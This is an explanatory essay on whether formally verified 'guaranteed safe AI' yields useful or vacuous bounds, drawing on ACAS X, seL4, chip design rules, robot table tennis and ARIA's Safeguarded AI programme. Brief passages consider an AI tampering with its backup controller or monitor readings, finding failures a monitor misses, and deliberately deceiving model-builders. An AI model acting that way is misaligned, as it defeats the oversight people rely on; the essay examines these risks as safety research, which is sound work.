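Once an AI has published the recipe for a poison, no backup controller can return the world to a safe state, because deleting the page doesn't remove the copies or make readers forget it. Under the simplex rule, the module has to check whether the state after publication is recoverable. If the text might be harmful, the state doesn't count as recoverable, and the module blocks the text. To approve it, the verifier must show that this particular text is unlikely to do harm at any later time, which is the long prediction that the design was meant to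 avoid.

Developers can make some actions reversible for a while. They can hold an email for an hour before sending it, or try new software on ten machines before installing it on ten thousand. The delay helps if the harm shows up during it. A faulty program may crash within the hour, but holding a manipulative email for an hour doesn't reveal the manipulation.

The AI also has to be unable to interfere with the backup controller. If the AI can drain the drone's battery or change the monitor's readings, the model has to include those actions, and states that looked recoverable may not be.

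### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless" to anyone who believed they had a guarantee, because a proof that the AI is safe should leave nothing to monitor.

Defenders can reply that the proof shows only that harm is improbable if the model is right, and that the monitor tests whether it is. This answers the charge of inconsistency. But the proof about the delivery robot's backup was valid for its equations, and the robot still ended up 11 metres off its path.

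The reply has a price, however. If the backup works whenever it starts in time, then

probability of harm ≤ θ + probability that the model fails and the backup starts too late.

The proof covers only θ. In the earlier example, a model with an error of 0.001 per step ran for 1,000 steps and had a failure probability of up to 0.63. A monitor that caught 99% of failures in time, and then kept the backup in control, would reduce this to about 0.006, which is still about 60 times a tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

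For the battery, engineers can measure the second term by staging failures. In an open setting they can't stage failures nobody has thought of, so the term has no proven limit. The proof then covers only one part of the system, and the system as a whole has no guarantee. Some supporters seem comfortable with this. The 2026 plan for Dalrymple's programme describes monitoring as defence in depth, and one researcher who works on the approach remarked that "guaranteed safe" is the wrong name for it if it is just one layer of protection among several.

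Staged tests may also give too favourable a figure, because an AI that searches through many options may, unlike a pump, find those the monitor misses.

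## Engineering fields where verified bounds are tight

In some fields, engineers have proved strong safety properties of real machines and software that still do useful work. Dalrymple had such fields in mind in 2024 when he listed seven criteria for the first applications of a gatekeeper.

Two of the criteria largely determine whether a bound can be tight. First, the field should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail, and the main difficulty should be its many parts. Second, the field should be predictable in principle, so that small differences in the starting state don't cause large errors in the forecast.

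The other five criteria concern whether a trial would be worthwhile. The problem should come in sizes from almost trivial to transformative, and there should be an existing method to compare with. Unreliability should be holding back AI in the field, and success should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the developers should have a plan to deal with it.

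Dalrymple's candidates include electricity grids, telephone networks, supply chains and aircraft. They also include weather, infectious disease and robots that work among people, which fit the first two criteria less well.

### Two aircraft on a collision course

ACAS X, a system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It looks up its advice in a table with tens of millions of entries, which its developers computed by weighing the probability of a near collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this advice in three steps:

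1. From the equations of motion, they derived a *safe region* for each piece of advice. If the other aircraft is in this region and the pilot follows the advice, the two never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.
2. They proved with a theorem prover that a pilot who gets only such advice, and follows it, never has a near collision.
3. They compared the entries in the table with the safe regions.

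This confirmed that parts of the table were safe. It also revealed situations where following the advice could lead to a near collision, and the researchers reported these situations to the developers.

If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of g until the aircraft reaches that rate. At those minimums, an aircraft in level flight gains 100 feet in about 5.5 seconds. The safe region for an immediate response excludes almost no safe positions, because the pilot may climb harder than the advice requires, and so an intruder outside the region could nearly always meet the aircraft on some permitted path.

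Most of the caution comes from the pilot's reaction time. The model allows five seconds, during which the pilot may accelerate vertically at up to a third of gravity. The table shows how much warning the pilot needs before an intruder at the same height comes within 500 feet horizontally.

| What the pilot does in the first five seconds | Warning needed |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.5 seconds |
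| Flies level, then responds | 10.5 seconds |
| Descends as hard as the model allows, then responds | 30 seconds |

A sound guarantee has to use the last figure, even though few pilots would dive just after an instruction to climb. Five seconds of unpredictable human behaviour loosens the bound far more than the physics of the aircraft does.

The proof assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. It also rejects any advice that isn't safe forever, even if ACAS X would have corrected it a few seconds later. Some of the mismatches in the table may therefore be false alarms.

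In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) let the intruder manoeuvre too. They proved that, from certain regions, the pilot can avoid a collision however the intruder manoeuvres within a known acceleration limit. They needed this limit because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a way to derive the formula for a safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry the safety proof over from one formula for the region to another, so engineers don't have to start again.

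A proven region also makes neural networks easier to check. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method for checking a network's advice against such a region. The resulting guarantee has no time limit, because the region's proof already covers the aircraft's motion. Tools that track the network and aircraft together step by step accumulate too much error to give such a guarantee for every state from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision.

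### An operating system and a helicopter

The strongest results concern software. The operating-system kernel seL4, which Ammann cites, controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its proof. The developers proved that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires. They also proved that the compiled program behaves like the code, and that the system can keep programs isolated from each other. The proof is about 480,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, compared with two for designing and writing the code.

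HACMS, a research programme of the US military agency DARPA, used such proofs to protect vehicles from hackers. At the start, professional attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and they took over a small quadcopter in flight.

Researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it:

- It has no memory errors of the kind that hackers often exploit.
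- It ignores every message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authorized sender.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

After 16 months, the attackers had another six weeks and found no way in. The new quadcopter still lacked some functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two parts, one for verified communications code and one for an ordinary Linux system with camera software. Boeing engineers set up a helicopter large enough for two pilots in a similar way. This time the attackers started with full control of the Linux part. They could destroy the camera software, but they couldn't break out of the Linux part or disturb the flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

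In this case the bound matched the measurement exactly, since the proof rules out any escape from the Linux part through the software and the attackers achieved none. The loss of performance was small, with 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, compared with 206 in a similar kernel without a proof.

But the proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers had no physical access, and they didn't cover radio jamming. Assumptions like these can fail. A testing project found 325 bugs in various compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, and all of those were either in a part that the proof didn't cover or in CompCert's model of the hardware. The testers used about six years of processor time looking for errors in the proven part and found none.

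Size is the other limitation. At seL4's rate, verifying a million lines of code would take 1,100 person-years. Dalrymple's programme, which has changed course to make computer security its first application, acknowledges in its 2026 plan that proof effort has scaled poorly, and relies on AI to change this.

### Rules for drawing chips

Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, points out that every engineering discipline has ways to simplify the world until people can solve its problems. His example is chip makers' *design rules*, which set limits such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. Designers who follow them can rely on the factory's measurements of its standard parts.

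Those measurements let engineers bound a chip's speed. Suppose a signal has to pass through 20 logic gates between one tick of the chip's clock and the next. A typical gate takes 20 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the slowest gate the manufacturer expects, in a hot chip at low voltage, takes 25. A timing checker adds up the slowest figures and gets 500 picoseconds, so it approves a clock speed of 2 gigahertz. A typical chip could run at 2.5 gigahertz, so the guaranteed speed is a fifth lower.

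The checker can be more cautious than this because it usually ignores what the gates compute, so it may add up the delays along a route that no signal ever takes. Engineers can set it to skip that route, but if a signal can take it, the guarantee is false.

The design rules also forbid some layouts that would have worked. Designers accept this because the permitted layouts let them build almost anything they want. The timing bound doesn't cover dust on the silicon, so factories test the finished chips. It also doesn't show that the chip computes the right answers, which needs a separate check.

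### Why these bounds are tight

In all three fields, the unknowns enter the model in only a few places. An aircraft's path follows from its acceleration, so Jeannin and colleagues had to allow for the pilot's reaction time and strength of response, but not for an unknown force that might move it sideways. A chip's speed depends on thousands of manufacturing details, but the factory's measurements reduce them to a few numbers for each type of gate.

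Feedback helps when a guarantee has to hold over a long time. The voltage controllers that Damare and colleagues verified with barrier certificates keep pushing the voltage back towards its target, so errors shrink instead of building up. ACAS X can give new advice every second, based on the current positions of the aircraft.

Most software is too hard to verify, even though it has no friction or weather to model. Fisher and colleagues advise against trying to verify existing code. Programmers who know they will have to prove something can choose the option that makes the proof easier. The CompCert compiler, for example, works in more than ten stages, so its developer could write a separate proof for each. The compiler and its proof took three person-years. The seL4 kernel took much longer, partly because a kernel is much harder to divide up. The researchers wrote much of the quadcopter's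 software in a new programming language, limited so that it can't produce memory errors.

They also chose to leave some software unverified. The quadcopter's camera software could be as unreliable as before, because the proof showed that it couldn't affect the flight controls.

Software designed to be proved correct usually runs somewhat slower. Programmers make software faster by adding shortcuts for common cases, but each shortcut needs its own proof, so verification teams stop adding them once the program is fast enough. Programs compiled with CompCert run 7–12% slower than those from an ordinary compiler at its usual settings, and a web browser with a verified core was 24% slower than its unverified counterpart.

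### A useful model with no bound

Nobody has a certified bound for robots that play table tennis, even though the game also obeys known physical laws and engineers can measure the ball thousands of times.

In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) describe the Google DeepMind robot that Ammann uses as an example. They modelled the bat's rubber with two spring-loaded joints (Ammann mentions three springs) and tried different settings until skills learned in simulation worked on the real robot. No single setting fitted both topspin and underspin, so the simulator switched between two. The robot's skills typically returned more than 80% of balls in simulation but a smaller share in reality, often because the ball landed just past the edge of the table. The robot still won 13 of its 29 matches, beating all the beginners but none of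 the most advanced players.

A newer robot is much better. It beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Conti, Yang and colleagues fitted the robot's models to 277 games in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (2026). Their model of the ball's flight is typically wrong by only 8 millimetres. But when they predicted where the ball would land after the robot hit it, the median error was 15 centimetres, and a quarter of the errors were larger than about 25 centimetres. The main cause of these errors was the contact with the bat, especially away from its centre, where the ball may hit an embossed logo or unevenly stretched rubber.

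These figures describe typical errors, but a guarantee needs a limit on the largest error. The opponent's half of the table is 1.37 metres long and 1.53 metres wide. If the error could never exceed 25 centimetres, engineers could guarantee that a shot lands on the table whenever the robot aims at the middle 43% of that area. With a limit of 60 centimetres, the safe area would shrink to 3%, and with a limit above 69 centimetres, the robot would have no safe place to aim.

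Conti and colleagues also discarded recorded flights that differed from the fitted flight model by more than 20 millimetres, because they attributed most of these to mislabelled data. This is sensible for training a robot, but to certify a bound, someone would have to explain each of those flights, since rare large errors are the ones that could exceed it.

The robot doesn't need a verified bound because a bad shot only loses a point. Its developers can find their mistakes by losing, but a power grid operator can't safely wait for a failure to reveal them.

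### Who writes the approved list?

Engineers can sometimes change a complicated world so that a simple model of it is enough. Omohundro, for example, proposes that DNA synthesis machines make only the sequences on a safety board's list. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine compares each order with the list and refuses anything that isn't on it. They could do this without knowing any biology, and the bound would be tight.

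The board now has to make the difficult judgement. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make that sequence, and the proof will still be valid. The board can't judge each entry separately, because customers could join approved pieces together. It also has to work fast enough to be useful. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of just 100 DNA letters, so almost all new designs start off the list. If the board used an AI to speed up its reviews, it would face the original problem of finding a reason to trust the AI's judgement about biology.

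The quadcopter also has an approved list, since it accepts only a fairly small set of messages. That list was much easier to write because engineers had decided what each message does, while nobody designed the effects of a DNA sequence. A valid message could still send an aircraft to the wrong place, so the HACMS researchers added a verified *geofence*, which overrides other commands when the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area.

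The list also has to be hard to bypass. The HACMS proofs assumed that attackers couldn't touch the vehicle, but the owner of a synthesis machine can, and could try to replace the part that checks the list. Omohundro wants machines that resist this kind of tampering. Every machine would also have to check the list, because a customer whose order was refused could take it to a machine that doesn't.

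Writing a list may work well for an AI that does a limited range of jobs. A warehouse robot might need only a few hundred types of movement, and its owners could fence off the area where it works.

### Where tight bounds end

Treatment with an insulin pump involves both tight and loose bounds. Engineers can measure the pump and prove that it never delivers more than a certain dose per hour. Whether that dose is safe depends on what the patient has eaten, how much they have exercised and how their body responds that day. Even if the model of the pump is almost exact, a sound model of the patient may have to allow for such a wide range of responses that no useful dose is provably safe.

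People also break the assumptions that make a model manageable. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany even though the predecessor of ACAS X had given both crews instructions. One crew instead followed an air traffic controller who had told them to do the opposite. The ACAS X proof assumes that the pilot complies within five seconds, so it wouldn't have covered this case. If the model included pilots who ignore the advice, no advice would be provably safe.

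In markets, people also react to each other. A supply-chain model can give an exact limit on how many crates fit in a lorry, but no physical law limits how many customers will place extra orders when they hear of a shortage. Stock exchanges have tried changing the environment by halting trading when prices fall too fast. This slows a crash but doesn't limit how low prices can be when trading resumes.

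An adversary can exploit even rare errors in a model. Conti and colleagues note that skilled opponents look for shots that the robot can't handle, so a small flaw in the model can lose the robot many points. But the bound for seL4 stayed tight even with professional attackers inside the computer, because they could act only through its software and the proof covered everything they could do that way. Cleaveland and colleagues could likewise allow for a hostile intruder because physics limits how fast an aircraft can accelerate, whereas no such limit is known for persuasion.

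The 2026 plan for Dalrymple's programme suggests a weaker aim for fields such as epidemiology, climate science and macroeconomics, where causes are uncertain and evidence is mixed. In these fields, it may be necessary to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could find that two parts of an epidemic model assume different infection rates, but it would miss an error that both parts share, such as wrongly assuming that people would stay at home when told to.

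## What advocates and critics expect of the remedies

Much of the dispute over vacuous guarantees is about how much the remedies will achieve. Advocates and critics have both made testable predictions, and two people have bet money on theirs.

### Many narrow applications

Ammann expects guaranteed safe AI to produce many narrow applications instead of one general system. One team would build a world model for a power grid and another for a supply chain, both using the same workflow. Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Ammann and others, gives an example in The Cognitive Revolution's 2024 interview *Guaranteed Safe AI*. He imagines an AI that makes plans for power infrastructure, with a verified chance of one in a million that a plan leaves its permitted limits.

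A safety record could hardly confirm that figure. Supporting a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million harmless plans. An operator who adopts a new plan every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, would need more than 28 years to reach that number. Checking whether the gatekeeper approves useful plans would take only weeks, so vacuity is the easier part of the prediction to test.

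Dalrymple's 2024 plan sets a target for the total value of AI systems with guarantees. He treats the AI race as a game in which each player decides whether to confine superhuman AI to such systems until the world can defend itself against rogue AI. In his model, players can rationally agree to this if the wait is shorter than 15 years and the systems earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn. He guesses that people currently expect 30 years and 3%. He puts the true figures after a successful programme at 10 years and 20%.

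A rough calculation connects this target to Ammann's prediction. Suppose unconstrained AI would be worth £1 trillion a year. Five percent of that is £50 billion, or 100 applications worth £500 million each. If each application took ten experts two years, the total would be 2,000 person-years, which would cost far less than £50 billion a year. It would be harder to find 100 fields of that size where a sound model approves enough useful actions. Ammann would be wrong if there were too few such fields, or if the tenth application took as much new work as the first.

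### Estimates that improve with computation

Bengio expects a guardrail's estimates of harm to get closer to the exact Bayesian answer as computing power grows, which would make them more trustworthy.

More computation can make a risk estimate more trustworthy without making the gatekeeper less cautious. Suppose an action can cause harm in two ways, one with probability 0.5 in 10,000 and the other with probability 2 in 10,000. A short search finds only the first, so a gatekeeper with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 approves the action. A longer search finds both, so the gatekeeper blocks it. The extra computation corrects a dangerous mistake but leaves the AI able to do less.

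Researchers could test Bengio's prediction on his exploding slot machine, where a computer can work out the exact probabilities. They could train increasingly large networks to estimate those probabilities and see whether the errors shrink. But even the guardrail that used the exact probabilities blocked almost every action when its plausibility cutoff was low enough for the proof to apply, so the guarantee could still be vacuous if he is right about the estimates.

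### Programs that come with proofs

Omohundro puts less weight on modelling the whole world. He wants AI to write software, hardware designs and control programs that come with proofs, and people to rebuild their infrastructure from these. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), he and Goldhaber sketch a hopeful scenario in which somebody adapts an openly available model in 2025 to write verified software, the model spreads, and the world's software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". They offered this as a possibility, not a forecast, but events can still be compared with it. They also reported that many researchers thought AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years.

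The researchers were roughly right about theorem proving. The vulnerabilities remain, as GPT-6 Astra showed in 2026 by finding previously unknown flaws in real products. Omohundro had called the human response the great unknown and suspected that big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters.

Omohundro suggested enclosing a program's possible values in intervals and proving that they stay out of the unsafe region. A critic replied in the comments that for a large language model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, the intervals would become so wide that the bounds would be vacuous.

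The critic's reason was that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With two significant digits, 10 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 10 if the computer starts from the left, because it rounds 10.4 down to 10 twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10.8 and rounds up to 11. Large models run on hardware where the order varies, and a sound bound has to hold for the worst order every time.

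The critic also thought this worst case was partly real, because an adversary who controlled the order of every addition might be able to push the model into dangerous behaviour. If so, the claim that the model is safe under every order would be false, and no better proof could establish it. Developers would have to assume that rounding errors are effectively random, and so consider which errors are probable rather than just possible, as they do when they use a budget of uncertainty.

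Omohundro agreed that bounding a large network might not be worthwhile. He proposed instead that the network write a small program or control policy and prove that it is safe. If the network can't do this, he wrote, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The critic replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". An experiment could settle this for any particular job by comparing how well the small proven program and the large network perform, but nobody in the exchange offered such a comparison.

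### A bet on an unpickable lock

Hatfield-Dodds supports some work on formal verification as part of a varied portfolio, but expects it to fail in the broad settings that its advocates describe. As an exercise, he asked readers of *Provably Safe AI* to write a world model and safety specification for a biology lab that would block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on genetically altering wild species. A rule that blocked all such research would be easy to write, but its safety guarantee would be vacuous.

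He also offered to bet against two of the projects on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list. One was a library of machine-learning methods with proven, nontrivial bounds on their behaviour. The other was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which he called "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Omohundro declined to bet, saying that he had claimed only that the projects should happen. A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The terms are:

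- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and somebody has made at least three matching copies.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different secure keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand.
- If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail.
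- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity. A member of the team that runs the forum settles disputes.

The requirement for 1,000 keys rules out a vacuous solution, since nobody can pick a solid block of steel either.

At these odds, the person who took the bet breaks even with a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of winning. They later put their chance below 10% because they had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. They didn't concede because they were unsure how far AI alone might get. The first deadline is now less than a month away.

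If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to make such a lock, the result will be weak evidence about whether one is possible. It will be better evidence about the advocates' priorities, since they included the lock in their list and two years was enough time to start work on it.

People could also dispute what a verified lock's proof covers. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) points out that any working lock must react differently to the right key, so an attacker with good enough instruments could detect the difference. Omohundro accepts that a security proof always applies to a particular class of attackers. His preferred design would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that the part an attacker can reach holds no information about the right key.

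### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test so far is Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA. Dalrymple designed it in 2024 to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically, and that nobody would use such an AI even if it could compete.

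The second claim is the closest to the charge of vacuity. The programme's machine-learning strand was supposed to address it by producing a learned controller for a complex and important system. The controller would have proven bounds on its probability of failure, and in simulation it would perform better and be more robust than controllers without a proof. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for this work.

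Dalrymple loosened the requirement early, in a 2024 revision of the plan. The strand could now use estimates that become correct only as computation grows without limit, as long as their developers used adversarial training. This admitted verifiers at level 7, one level below those that Dalrymple and colleagues count as strong. He said he wanted to include every approach he was interested in exploring. The change made a useful result more likely, but success with such an estimate would not have shown that a sound bound can be useful.

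The programme then changed course in several steps.

| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | ARIA cancels the machine-learning strand and spends more on tools for modelling and proof | General-purpose AI will probably gain the necessary abilities anyway |
| By April 2026 | ARIA drops a second round of projects on physical systems and turns to cybersecurity | AI has advanced faster than expected, and dangerous models may become openly available |
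| May 2026 | The new plan gives up the goal of international agreement on gatekeepers | Agreement in time has become less likely |

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had also thought that probably no team would be selected for the £18 million, because a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable. When a colleague suggested stopping the selection immediately, he quickly agreed.

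Dalrymple's programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This would reduce the danger only if the most dangerous models weren't also available without a gatekeeper. ARIA now considers that hope falsified, which is why the physical projects were dropped. It wants to make society harder to attack instead.

None of these explanations mentions loose bounds, so the pivot isn't an admission that the guarantees were vacuous. The programme doesn't refute the critics either, because ARIA cancelled the strand that would have tested their central prediction by comparing a proven controller with ordinary ones.

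The original work on physical systems continues on a smaller scale. Nine teams received funding for it, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and they can finish their projects. One team studies the supply of medicines. It has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. It is now working with companies on AI tools. This suggests that medicine supply can be modelled and that people want the tools. To show whether its safety guarantees are vacuous, the team would have to measure what share of good plans a verifier can approve.

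Ammann took over as director of Dalrymple's programme in 2026 (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). Her plan starts with software and leaves models with imprecise probabilities for later. Dalrymple's stated reasons for preferring information technology were that results come faster there and that tools for software can also help people supervise AI systems that do research.

ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to *ARIA*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for a further call that opened in September 2026, teams work in eight-week cycles and a central team of attackers tests each verified system. If the attackers break a property that a team has proved, the model behind the proof was wrong.

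These projects could show that AI makes proofs about production software practical. They would be much weaker evidence about streets, patients or persuasion, because software is one of the fields where sound bounds were already tight. A better test of Ammann's wider prediction would be whether the approach also works on physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027, and the plan leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

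### When proofs become cheap

Many advocates have counted on AI to do the work that made verification so expensive, and they were right about proofs. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. An AI that can produce such a proof should also be able to write many of the long, tedious proofs that software needs.

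Ehrenborg, in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, cautions that AI's most impressive proofs are of mathematical theorems, and that the techniques behind them don't carry over directly to verifying software. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, however, Tegmark describes an AI that proves human-written code meets its specification. It had succeeded 68% of the time a year earlier, and he reports that such systems are getting much better.

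ARIA has responded by raising its ambitions. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether verification with AI is ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs, when programmers around the world had to fix software that stored years as two digits.

None of this reduces ignorance about the world. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof from a set of axioms only for statements that are true in every world where the axioms hold. Omohundro claims more than this when he argues from the theorem that every safety property a system really has also has a formal proof. With the ±25 MW forecast for the power line, even a request that is actually safe would overload the line in some world that the model allows, so no AI could prove it safe, however good it is at mathematics.

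AI can therefore remove looseness caused by a coarse calculation, perhaps even for the docking spacecraft. Where data are missing, as with a new pump, AI could design better tests and analyse the results, but somebody would still have to run the pumps to collect the data.

Dickson predicted this division before the recent proofs. He expected AI to help with proving, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in writing the model and the specification. If that work needs superhuman AI, he added, the help will arrive too late. Ammann replied that AI assistants will soon draft parts of models, suggest corrections and look for cases that would surprise the human experts. She doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because its mistakes or deliberate deception could then end up in the model.

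Her 2026 plan comes close to Dickson's view of where the difficulty lies. She expects that as proofs multiply, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. She and Dickson still disagree about whether people and AI together can make those assumptions both true and narrow enough to be useful.
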